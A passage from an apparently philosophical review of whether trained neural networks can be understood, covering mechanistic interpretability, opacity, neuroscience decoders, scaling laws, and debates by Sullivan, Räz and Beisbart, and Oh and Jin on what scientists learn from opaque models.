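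The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are the example of recomposition. One of the researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the team's account of the circuit, and this artificial detector responded to images much as the trained one did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test because a wrong account would probably not have produced such similar behavior.

Proponents defend the approach mainly by what it lets people predict and control. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the important parts of a picture would have pointed to the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these units can expect written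 labels to mislead CLIP in other pictures too.

One objection is that large networks have too many parameters. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for patterns, and that one pattern can cover many parameters and recur across a network. InceptionV1, for instance, has families of units that detect the same shape at different angles. Another objection is that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network does. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists regularly invent new ones. These replies show that the work is worth attempting, but they can't show that it will succeed, and Kästner and Crook say that only trying will reveal how far a given network can be broken down into parts. They also want to explain how systems work as a whole, but their main example covers only the first five layers of one network.

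Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is a single correct way to divide up a network. A sparse autoencoder may find a few broad features or split them into many narrow ones, depending on how researchers set it up. Researchers often take this to mean that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and they would judge a network's decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

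This seems right about levels, but it doesn't make every decomposition acceptable. The Clock and the Pizza predict different scores for 2 + 6, and at most one of those predictions can be correct, so they are not two levels of description of one network.

Williams and colleagues also note that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a direction, and for the property it stands for, such as being an apostrophe. The difference matters because an autoencoder finds only the directions, and some of them may not stand for anything people have a word for. They also advise researchers to make more use of behaviour when looking for mechanisms. When Zhong and colleagues cut the Pizza network down to one circle, it had trouble with nearly opposite inputs, which is a good example of behaviour that reveals an algorithm.

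### What users of the account can foresee

As with the two-unit network, a person who knows only what the addition network computes can predict all its answers, so she passes de Regt and Dieks's test for those answers. To find out what knowing the mechanism adds, we can apply the test to the Clock account, which represents the network.

People who know the account can foresee, without calculating, several things that they could not foresee from knowing only that the network adds. The scores depend only on a + b − c, so raising one input by ten and lowering the other by ten should leave all of them almost unchanged. Removing one frequency should reduce the right answer's lead, and removing four should leave hardly any lead. If only frequency 14 remained, the scores would rise and fall 14 times over the 113 possible answers, with a peak about every eight. The highest-scoring wrong answers would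 therefore be about eight away from the right answer, while the numbers next to it would score lower. Similarly, people who know the Pizza account can tell which pairs would be affected most by damage to the network.

So the addition network is intelligible in de Regt and Dieks's sense, at least to people who know some trigonometry. Park (2026) stresses in *Automation Without Understanding* that Nanda and colleagues could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure, that is, patterns made of regular waves.

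Networks that multiply modulo a prime provide further evidence. Researchers had broken these networks' activity down into waves, as they had for addition, and found a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so 3 × 5 is 3⁶, which leaves the remainder 1. Multiplying numbers therefore only requires adding their exponents. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, a few clean frequencies appeared, and the network turned out to be adding on a circle, as the addition networks do. Such networks became intelligible when researchers found the right mathematics, without any change to the weights. This supports the view that intelligibility belongs to a model together with its users.

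It also makes the result harder to extend. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on one task. They knew exactly what the network was computing, and mathematicians had worked out the relevant theory long before. Researchers who study a network that recognises dogs have no exact definition of a dog and no established theory for working out which patterns to look for.

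## The view that trained networks cannot be made intelligible

Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that a network that recognises photographs or steers a robotic arm will ever be decoded as fully as the one Nanda and colleagues studied. Most argue that the best networks will stay harder to understand than the models they replace, or that people can understand how to train a network but not what training produces. They do not claim that decoding one this fully is impossible.

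### Kinds of opacity

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its relevant elements at that time. He called it essentially opaque if nobody with human abilities could ever know them all. Learning more can remove only the first kind of opacity.

Counting the steps in a network's computation is not enough to show that the network is unintelligible. Someone would also have to show that no manageable set of facts about the network is enough to understand it. If every multiplication counts as relevant, any large network is essentially opaque, because no one could check them all in a lifetime. But by that standard the air in a heated vessel is essentially opaque too, and physicists reason about it easily, since the path of one molecule makes no difference to the pressure. Similarly,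 Nanda and colleagues replaced most of their network's hidden units with formulas, and it worked as well as before.

Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things a person can know about a program: its algorithm, the code that carries out the algorithm, and what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. For the two-unit network, a person knows the algorithm if she knows that it subtracts b from a in one unit and a from b in the other. A programmer may know the code, and a technician who traces a wrong answer to a faulty memory chip knows about the run. Engineers usually have the code of a large network and can record a run in full, but they do not know the algorithm that training produced.

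Florian Boge distinguishes not knowing how a network works from not knowing what it has learned. Researchers can reduce either kind of ignorance without reducing the other. For example, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer of a network held about the input and the right answer during training. They reported that the layers first gained information about the answer and then lost information about the input, although later work found that this result depends on the type of unit. The study used artificial patterns of dots that could have stood for anything, so it was only about how networks learn.

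Chang and colleagues found out what a network relied on without looking at its layers. The network had to detect a hypothetical new particle in simulated collisions. The researchers adjusted the data so that a chosen quantity, such as the particle's mass, no longer gave any clue, and then checked how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, removing the mass clue was enough to destroy the network's ability to detect it. For another, the network kept some of its ability until they also removed a clue about the angles at which particles flew apart.

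This method works only if researchers can list the quantities that might matter. Boge worries mainly about networks that sort data without labels from physicists. Such a network might pick out traces of something physicists have no concept for, and then they would not know which quantity to remove.

### Reading movements from the brain

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists have gained accuracy by using neural networks but lost understanding. She judges models by CIT₁, the test of whether scientists can foresee consequences without exact calculation. Her cases are models of how a neuron responds to something:

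response = f(external state)

In the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, the external state is the movement a person intends to make. A program called a decoder infers the intended movement from the neural responses, so that someone with electrodes in the brain can move a cursor or a robotic arm.

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner introduced a simple decoder, the population vector algorithm, in 1986. It treats each neuron as having a preferred direction and a firing rate that depends on the angle between that direction and the intended one:

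rate = b + m cos(θ − θₚ)

Here θ is the intended direction, θₚ the preferred direction, b the neuron's average rate and m the amount by which the rate varies. The decoder draws an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, with a longer arrow the further the neuron's firing rate is above its average, and adds up the arrows. Suppose only two neurons matter: one that prefers "down" fires 30 times a second above its average, and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times a second above its average. The decoder then predicts a downward movement about 18 degrees to the left. A neuroscientist can see without calculating that faster firing in the "left" neuron would turn the predicted movement further left.

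The algorithm assumes that typical neurons follow the cosine curve and that their preferred directions are evenly spread. Both assumptions are false, but neuroscientists used simple linear decoders like this one for nearly three decades.

In 2006 Wu and colleagues improved on it with the Kalman filter, which combines the neurons' signals with an expectation about how the movement will continue. In the simplest case,

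estimate = expected + K × (reading − expected).

If the filter predicts a speed of 10 centimetres a second, the neural recordings give 20, and K is 0.3, the estimate is 13. This smooths out noise that would otherwise make the arm jitter. The filter still uses a linear relation between firing and movement, and people can reason about how it behaves. For example, noisier recordings call for a smaller K, which makes the arm steadier but slower to respond.

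Sussillo and colleagues then trained a recurrent neural network, whose units feed back into one another, to link brain activity directly to intended movements. Users reached their targets faster with it than with a Kalman filter. A later version was also more accurate than the best Kalman filter and was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons, partly because it could learn from months of varied recordings. But its builders cannot explain, even roughly, how it relates firing rates to the speed of the intended movement.

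### Predicting what visual neurons do

Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in models of vision. The early models of cells in the retina and the primary visual cortex add up the light in one region of the image, subtract the light in another, and convert the result into a firing rate:

response = g(light in excitatory region − light in inhibitory region)

Anyone can see from this that more light in the excitatory region will make the neuron fire faster. The models predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail on natural images. Later models added neurons' effects on one another. In David Heeger's 1992 normalisation model, for instance, the combined activity of neighbouring neurons reduces each neuron's response. These later models also had trouble with natural images.

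Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, did much better. McIntosh and colleagues trained networks on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of either natural scenes or random flicker. Even the network trained on flicker predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which earlier models could not do. Cadena and colleagues had similar success with neurons in the visual cortex. Neither group obtained a statement of the function its network had learned.

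### Why the trade-off might last

According to Chirimuuta, the older models are intelligible for four reasons. People can visualise them as wiring diagrams that suggest how neurons might produce the responses. The modellers state their assumptions about what neurons do. The models are linear, or nearly so, meaning that the output changes in proportion to the input. They are also functionally transparent, a term she adapts from Creel to mean that the modeller knows the function relating inputs to outputs.

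The networks in her two cases have none of these qualities. Even a diagram of their units would not help, because the units do not stand for brain cells. Neuroscientists chose these networks only for their ability to approximate almost any function.

She accepts that researchers may make such networks more intelligible, and even imagines them writing out the function inside one as an equation. The equation would still be non-linear and have far more terms than the older models, so a neuroscientist could not see from it how a change in one quantity would affect the rest. The networks predict well because they capture complicated relationships that the older models leave out, but those omissions make the older models easy to reason with. She therefore concludes that however much progress researchers make, the networks will remain less intelligible than the models people built by hand. She expects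 the same wherever a system is complicated and scientists need predictions that hold outside the laboratory, as they do in medicine.

Failing CIT₁ does not make a model unintelligible, since the test gives only a sufficient condition. Chirimuuta's four qualities strengthen the case for unintelligibility because they explain why people fail the test. Her step from a long equation to a function that nobody can reason with is weaker. Networks that multiply modulo a prime also looked hard to follow until researchers reordered the numbers, and the same might happen with a decoder. Chirimuuta could reply that multiplication was already simple, whereas a neuron's response to a film may have no simple description. Her cases do not settle this, though results in complexity theory are relevant.

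She also points out that a network leaves open the important question of why a neuron computes this function and not another. Neuroscientists could argue that the functions in the older models were efficient ways to code visual information, but they can't make that argument about a function nobody has stated.

Since the older models are false, Chirimuuta concludes, like de Regt and Elgin, that understanding does not require true explanations. Strevens could accept part of this, because a simple model can correctly explain how a neuron responds to a bar of light if the interactions it leaves out make no difference to that response. Those interactions do make a difference to how the neuron responds to natural scenes, so he would say that the model gives no understanding of those responses, however easy it is to use.

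### Understanding the brain with a model that is hard to understand

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, grant that accurate models may be harder to understand than simple ones, but deny that neuroscientists who use them must understand the brain less well. On their view, a network is opaque partly because training does not supply an explanation of how it works, and partly because that explanation may be complicated. Researchers can supply a missing explanation by analysing the network. They may be unable to simplify it, but they may still learn more about the brain from it than from a simple but wrong one.

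In their example, a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding up two of them, which he can do perfectly in his head. Alice has an accurate model with five terms, but she always forgets the last one and works out

0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄,

sometimes with the multipliers mixed up. To see the difference, suppose that the missing term is 0.1x₅ and that the five factors are 2, 1, 6, 5 and 4. The right answer is then 8.1. Bob predicts 3, and Alice predicts 7.7, or 7.8 if she swaps the first two multipliers. Bob understands his model better than Alice understands hers, but she has the better grasp of the behaviour.

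The example shows that someone can understand a model and its target to different degrees, which is enough to refute a trade-off in principle. It is less helpful for actual decoders, because Alice knows what four of her five terms are, while the builders of the recurrent network could not state any part of its function. She also only makes predictions, whereas Crook and Kästner themselves think that understanding includes being able to answer many kinds of questions and to intervene. A network's users also need evidence that it matches its target, as Emily Sullivan has stressed. Crook and Kästner agree that only research can show whether scientists gain understanding from complex models.

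They have a better example from research on working memory. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory, some with connections that change strength briefly after use and some without. Both kinds kept the items in memory despite distractions. The networks with changeable connections lost their memory more gradually when the researchers removed connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. This gives neuroscientists some reason to think that brains use such connections to remember things. The researchers got this evidence by comparing networks with different designs, without needing to decode any of them.

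Crook and Kästner also want neuroscientists to look for parts in trained networks and then check whether brains have similar ones. Willeke and colleagues have started doing this. They found that the images that most excite neurons in one area of the macaque visual cortex resemble those that excite units in InceptionV1, and they suggest using networks to predict how these neurons respond to boundaries between colours. Unlike the memory experiment, this approach requires researchers to explain more of a network than they have so far.

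### Describing the recipe instead of the result

Lillicrap and Kording would like neuroscientists to do more work like that of Kozachkov and colleagues. They argue that people can understand a network's architecture, its objective (the measure of error that training reduces), and its learning and optimisation methods, because these fit into a few equations or pages of code, whereas the data do not. An engineer can tell a colleague where to find a million labelled photographs, but the colleague could look at every one and still not grasp them as a whole.

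Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the problem with games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go that well, and any short set leaves out much that would improve a player's game. They think that recognising objects is more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and neither fact follows from the other. In 2019, researchers could not readily shrink photo-classifying networks to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and even networks of that size were not in a form that people could understand.

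Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that a few quantities could summarise a brain the way temperature and pressure summarise a gas. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, but each brain cell may be different and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. The units of a trained network also differ from one another, so the comparison with gases is doubtful for networks too.

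This is a good argument that nobody will find a short description that can do a large network's job, but a weaker one against a short description of how the network does it. Nobody can shorten a telephone directory much without losing numbers, but anyone can understand how it works. A network might likewise store a huge number of unrelated facts in a way that people could explain briefly.

Others are more hopeful. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), Grace Lindsay agrees that the data are the part nobody can state compactly, but suggests that the networks have shorter descriptions than researchers have found. Only certain sets of weights work well, so those sets may share essential properties. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson replies to Lillicrap and Kording that a model one group of scientists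 finds unintelligible may become intelligible as they develop new tools and concepts. Thompson adds that the true explanation of some brain functions may be complex, so scientists who insist on simplicity could miss it.

### What scaling laws let people foresee

People who understand the recipe for a network should be able to say what will happen when they change it. For language models, they can do this to some extent with scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's loss to the amount of computation, data or parameters. The loss here measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. One common form is

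L = E + A/Cᵃ,

where L is the loss and C the amount of computation. E, A and a are constants, and E is the loss that would remain however much computation engineers used.

Suppose a is 0.05 and the part of the loss that computation can reduce, A/Cᵃ, is now 1. With ten times as much computation it falls to 0.89, with a hundred times to 0.79, and with a thousand times to 0.71. Each tenfold increase helps less than the one before. If engineers multiply the computation by the same factor every year, progress should slow.

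Anyone who knows the law can foresee this without exact calculation, so training is intelligible in this respect even if the trained network is not. But the law doesn't explain why a is 0.05 and not 0.5. People who use it can predict whether the loss will rise or fall but not when the law will stop holding, much like the chemistry student who knows the gas law but has no picture of the molecules.

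In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, measured after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the research organisation METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times faster. Someone who extrapolated a scaling law, assuming steady growth in computation, would have expected the decline to slow.

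This does not refute scaling laws, which relate loss to computation under a given training recipe. Cotra and colleagues plotted loss against release dates, and between two dates a company can change its recipe or suddenly use far more computation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI did both after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company solved its problems, applied two years of research at once, and used its spare computing power for a series of larger runs. That would fit the laws, but nobody could have predicted it from them, because they don't predict when engineers will find a better recipe.

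People also cannot tell from the loss alone how capable the finished model will be. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that researchers can use the loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

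Scaling laws also describe only average performance. Suppose a hospital could forecast exactly how much better a larger network would predict deaths from pneumonia. Its doctors still could not tell from the forecast whether the network would treat asthma as a sign of low risk.

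## Whether science needs to understand the networks it uses

Perhaps doctors can use a network to learn why people die of pneumonia even if they don't know what it does with a patient's asthma. Chirimuuta holds that neuroscientists lost understanding when they turned to networks they could not follow. Sullivan is more optimistic, arguing in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can use a network to understand the world without knowing much about how it works. In her view, the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon it models, which she calls link uncertainty.

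### Coins on a checkerboard

Sullivan starts with a model that is easy to follow. Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether a city could become racially segregated through people's preferences alone, without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard, left some squares empty, and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70 percent of its neighbours were of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three are of its own kind and moves if only two are. The rule lets a coin stay even when most of its neighbours are of the other kind, yet after enough moves the board separates into blocks of each kind.

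Schelling had a how-possibly explanation of segregation, but not a how-actually explanation, which would identify what produces it in real cities. In the early 1990s, W. A. V. Clark tested the idea on real populations and found limited evidence that such preferences are one actual cause. The model had not changed, and people understood it no better than before. According to Sullivan, they could now begin to use it to understand real segregation because the link between the two was less uncertain. If discrimination had turned out to cause all segregation, the model would not have explained any of it, even though its rule was clear.

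As with the two-unit network and the wall, understanding the model was not enough to understand the world with it. Sullivan also has to show that scientists don't need to understand the model to do so.

### Details that make no difference

For this she turns to how a program does its work. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. One program keeps a running product: 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040. Another rewrites the factorial of 7 as 7 times the factorial of 6, then the factorial of 6 as 6 times the factorial of 5, and so on, and multiplies only after it has reached 1. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials can explain a change in the climate without knowing which program the model uses.

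Schelling's model works equally well with coins or on a computer, in any programming language. Nobody has to follow a particular coin to see why the coins separate into groups. Sullivan concludes that people can use a model to understand the world without knowing how it carries out its steps, unless those details affect the result they want to explain.

She accepts that we could not explain anything with Schelling's model if all we knew about it was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. But she thinks engineers know more than this about their networks. They choose the layers, the data and the training method, and they test the trained network on new cases. They can also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Such a map can show that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

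### Three networks with different links

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained the first, Deep Patient, on the medical records of about 700,000 people. In a test on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, it raised the accuracy of predictions by 15 percent. It was good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to foresee. One of its builders, Joel Dudley, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

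Deep Patient had unexpected trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its builders suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. This suggests that Deep Patient partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, not only the diseases themselves. Sullivan therefore thinks the model offers how-possibly explanations and hypotheses to test. To explain why people actually become ill, researchers would need further evidence, such as clinical trials or studies that follow patients for years.

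A network that detects melanoma from photographs of moles has a much better link to its target. Dermatologists know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they use appearance to decide when to take a biopsy. Sullivan thinks doctors can use this network to understand why a mole needs attention, although mostly for white patients, because most of the training photographs showed white skin.

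Her example of a very poor link is a network that Wang and Kosinski trained to infer sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person in a pair, it correctly identified which one was gay 91 percent of the time for men and 83 percent for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also picked up grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. Other research counted against the theory too. So despite the network's accuracy, Sullivan denies that anyone can use it to understand the origins of sexual orientation.

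The comparison is good evidence that links matter, because the networks differ in their links and are about equally opaque. But because their opacity is so similar, the comparison cannot show that opacity doesn't matter. To find that out, we would have to compare networks with equally good links that people understand to different degrees.

### Räz and Beisbart's reply

Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, reviews the dispute that followed. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that Sullivan is right only in a weak sense of "understanding". They agree that scientists can use networks to make accurate predictions, get ideas about possible causes, and decide what to study next, all of which can improve their objectual understanding of a subject. But they argue that explanatory understanding requires something close to an account of what happens.

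They even doubt that Deep Patient offers a how-possibly explanation like Schelling's, which shows how segregation could arise. Deep Patient shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but not how it could arise.

Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with factorials. The climate scientist can ignore how her program computes a factorial because she knows what a factorial is, and one sentence defines it for every number. Nobody can give such a definition of what a network for reading handwritten digits computes. Even if each pixel is black or white, there are about 10²³⁶ possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard collection contains only 70,000 labeled ones. Saliency maps help little, since each one concerns a single picture. Some popular ways of making them gave similar maps even after researchers had randomized the network's weights.

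Researchers also do not fully understand why networks do well on new cases. Zhang and colleagues gave training pictures random labels, and networks learned those labels anyway. The networks must have memorised them, as there was no pattern to find. Networks of the same kind could therefore have memorised the correct labels too, but they learned something that also worked for new pictures. Räz and Beisbart argue that until researchers can explain why, they cannot rule out that a particular network succeeds for the wrong reasons, like a model that treats asthma as a sign of low risk.

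Sullivan could attribute this fault to a poor link between the network and its target. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding the fault requires knowing which features the network uses and how it combines them. If researchers must look inside a network to establish the link, they cannot treat opacity and link uncertainty as separate problems. Räz and Beisbart's answer seems right for the pneumonia models, because accurate predictions for other patients in the same hospitals would not have revealed the fault. It applies less to the melanoma network if dermatologists can check its results by biopsy.

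### What Sullivan has said since

*Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (Sullivan 2022) replies to two other critics, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, but it also bears on this objection. Sullivan says that people must know the general task a network performs, and that how much more they must know depends on what they want to understand. Knowing which inputs matter most can help reduce link uncertainty. Even so, she thinks scientists resolve it mainly with outside evidence and comparisons with other models. She adds that a network can lead scientists to an explanation without being one itself, though they must then support that explanation by other means.

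This is a large concession to Räz and Beisbart. If knowing what a network uses sometimes helps to establish the link, the remaining disagreement is about how often scientists need that knowledge and how much of it they need. Sullivan's claim that a network can lead to an explanation is easier to defend than the claim that it provides one.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that scientists are missing the mechanism, not the link. A network trained on real data has an empirical basis that Schelling's checkerboard lacked, and the relationships it finds are often real, but scientists still don't know what produces them. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty and compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe a phenomenon without explaining what produces it. The gas law is such a model for a student who has never heard of molecules, and so is the asthma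 pattern for someone who doesn't know how hospitals treat asthmatics.

### Five conditions and a weather forecast

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart asked what scientists would need in order to understand an event by predicting it with a network. His example is a weather forecast. Weyn and colleagues trained networks to predict four quantities, including the temperature two metres above the ground, at points across the globe. Each network took the values at two times and predicted them for the next two. The combined forecasts of 32 networks were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather centre, although the researchers had used almost no knowledge of how weather works. Later networks have outperformed traditional weather models.

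Suppose a scientist who trained such a network uses it to correctly predict that Bern will be six degrees colder the next day. Does she understand why it got colder? Beisbart draws five conditions for understanding from existing accounts, including de Regt's theory and Hills's six abilities. He keeps them general so that people who disagree about what an explanation is can still accept them.

| Condition | What it requires | The scientist in Bern |
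|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An argument that leads to the event and includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, with nothing irrelevant | She cannot tell whether the network contains one |
| Correctness | The explanation is true, or at least fits the important data | Good forecasts are evidence of this only if there is an explanation to assess |
| Acceptance | She believes the explanation, or accepts it in some weaker sense | At most, she can accept that the network contains one |
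| Inferential ability | She can use the explanation to work out what would happen in other cases | She can run the network again, but she has no explanation to reason from |
| Justification | She has good reasons for accepting the explanation | The network's record supports its forecasts more than any explanation |

To look for an explanation, Beisbart writes the prediction out as an argument. For the weather in Bern it would go roughly like this:

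1. Today's temperatures, pressures and other inputs have certain values.
2. Tomorrow's weather depends on these values according to the function f, where f is whatever the network computes.
3. Therefore, Bern will be six degrees colder tomorrow.

The argument may be sound, and the network's record gives the scientist some reason to believe the second premise. But that premise doesn't identify a law, a cause or a mechanism. Someone who asks why Bern got colder learns only that the weather changed in the way the network computed. The scientist might be able to break f down into assumptions that do explain the weather, but would have to know much more about the network first.

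Traditional forecasters use simulations that are also too long for anyone to follow step by step. However, their programmers put in the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a small volume of air, leaving out the effects of the Earth's rotation, they amount to

density × acceleration = pressure force + friction + weight,

with each force measured per unit of volume. The second premise can now state that air obeys these equations, or an approximation to them. A forecaster can use this premise to explain why air accelerates from high pressure towards low pressure, and engineers use the same equations for water in pipes. Beisbart concludes that the length of a computation isn't the main obstacle to understanding. People know that the simulation contains explanatory laws even if they can't check its arithmetic, but they do not know this about the network.

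Beisbart then considers how the scientist might at least partly meet the conditions. She might trust that the network contains the right explanation without knowing what it is, which he compares to trusting that a friend knows where the party is. Or she might use the network for so long that she can foresee when it will predict a thunderstorm, and so pass de Regt and Dieks's test. Beisbart says she would then have some objectual understanding of the weather, but no explanation of the storm, which de Regt's criterion for understanding phenomena also requires.

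Beisbart's argument also challenges Sullivan's idea that the link is what matters. If researchers had overwhelming evidence that the network tracks the weather correctly, there would be little link uncertainty, at least about its predictions. But the scientist still could not explain why Bern got colder.

### Learning from many runs

Scientists usually do more with a model than make a single prediction. Knüsel and Baumberger, whose work Beisbart discusses, trained a model made of many decision trees on monthly temperatures and on factors that affect how much energy the Earth absorbs. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included the human contribution to these factors, but not when they left it out. This suggests that human activity caused at least part of the warming. Researchers could use a neural network in the same way.

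Beisbart accepts that researchers can find causes in this way without knowing how a model works inside. But they need to know that the model tracks the right relationship and that, in the real world, changing one input would not coincide with a change in a cause the model omits. The pneumonia data omitted such a cause, the intensive treatment that made asthmatics less likely to die. Even when the method works, it identifies one cause but not how that cause acts.

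### Recovering Newton's law

Sometimes researchers can show that a network does contain an explanation. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the observed orbits of planets and other bodies in the solar system. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit the numbers, on what the network had learned. It found Newton's law of gravitation:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

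F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network also recovered the masses, which the researchers had not supplied either.

But they had supplied much of the physics. They gave the network a structure in which each connection between two bodies stood for a force, and they assumed Newton's second and third laws, which relate force to acceleration and make the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. The network had to learn only how strong the forces were. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Learning the forces was still a considerable achievement, because many bodies pull on one another at once, but it does not show that researchers can get an explanation out of a network they built without one.

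In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt describe networks that needed less help. Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum and forced all the information through a layer with only a few units. The units came to track the two constants in the pendulum's equation, one for the restoring force and one for the damping, although the network had never received the equation. Another network of this kind learned to predict where the Sun and planets appear from Earth, and its narrow layer came to represent angles that describe the planets' orbits around the Sun.

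These results are better evidence that training can find physically important quantities. But the researchers recognised the constants and angles because physicists already had the theories that contain them. Boge and de Regt add that if physicists had no concept for such a quantity, a network might lead them to a discovery that nobody could yet understand.

Building theory into a network may also make it clearer what the network represents. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that generic networks do not clearly represent their targets, but that constraints from theory can give grounds for saying that a network does. The connections in Lemos and colleagues' network represented forces from the start, whereas nobody decided in advance what the hidden units of a generic weather network would represent.

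### A perfect model with a perfect explanation

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that researchers could not learn how the world works from a complete explanation of a network's workings, even if the network predicted perfectly. Reliability is a match between the network's outputs and what happens in the world, and faithfulness is a match between an explanation and the network. Neither involves comparing the network's inner structure with the causes and mechanisms of the phenomenon.

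They begin with networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays from the same sources as the training data. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that tell radiologists which side of the body is which. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by swapping the markers between positive and negative X-rays, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

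The maps were faithful, but they highlighted the markers just as they did cloudy areas of the lungs. To tell which was a sign of disease, the researchers needed to know what radiologists look for and where the X-rays came from.

Now suppose a misleading feature is present at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues' data suggest a possible example, the way patients are positioned for the X-ray. If sick patients always lie one way and healthy patients another, a network that detects the position will make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, however many hospitals they are tested at. Researchers could tell the two networks apart with an X-ray that shows disease in a patient positioned like the healthy ones, but no such X-ray will turn up by chance. They would have to create one, by adding signs of disease to a healthy patient's X-ray without changing the position, or find a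 ward that positions everyone the same way. Either way, they must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals work.

Oh and Jin finally imagine a network that uses no misleading feature and is right about every possible case. Its structure could still differ from the world's, because different mechanisms can produce the same results. For example, networks can add perfectly using either the Clock or the Pizza method. If some natural process added numbers by the Clock method, a Pizza network could predict its results perfectly, but a faithful account of how the network adds would be wrong about the process.

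Four kinds of outside evidence could support a claim about the world's structure: an independent theory of the phenomenon, similar findings in systems whose structure scientists already know, earlier experiments that support the proposed mechanism, and experiments on the phenomenon itself. Researchers can also build causal assumptions into the network, as Lemos and colleagues did with forces. Those assumptions then need support from elsewhere, and the network may still carry out each step differently from nature.

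Oh and Jin's reasoning is sound, but it applies to theories as well as to networks. Physicists cannot deduce from successful predictions alone that a theory describes the right mechanism, but they treat success across many different phenomena as evidence that it does. Beisbart considers the same inference for networks. If one network correctly predicted an extremely wide range of things, it would plausibly have picked up the relevant laws. He thinks present networks cover too narrow a range, so correlations alone could explain their success.

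The X-ray case also shows why faithful explanations are worth having. Without the saliency maps, the researchers might not have thought to swap the markers. Understanding the network helped them choose what to test, even though it did not help them learn how COVID-19 affects the lungs.

### Discovery and justification

Eamon Duede argues that opacity matters much less when scientists use a network only to decide what to investigate than when they treat its output as a finding in its own right. The first use belongs to what philosophers call the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the second to the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. Beisbart agrees that networks are useful for discovery, and his condition of justification concerns the later work of showing that the ideas are right.

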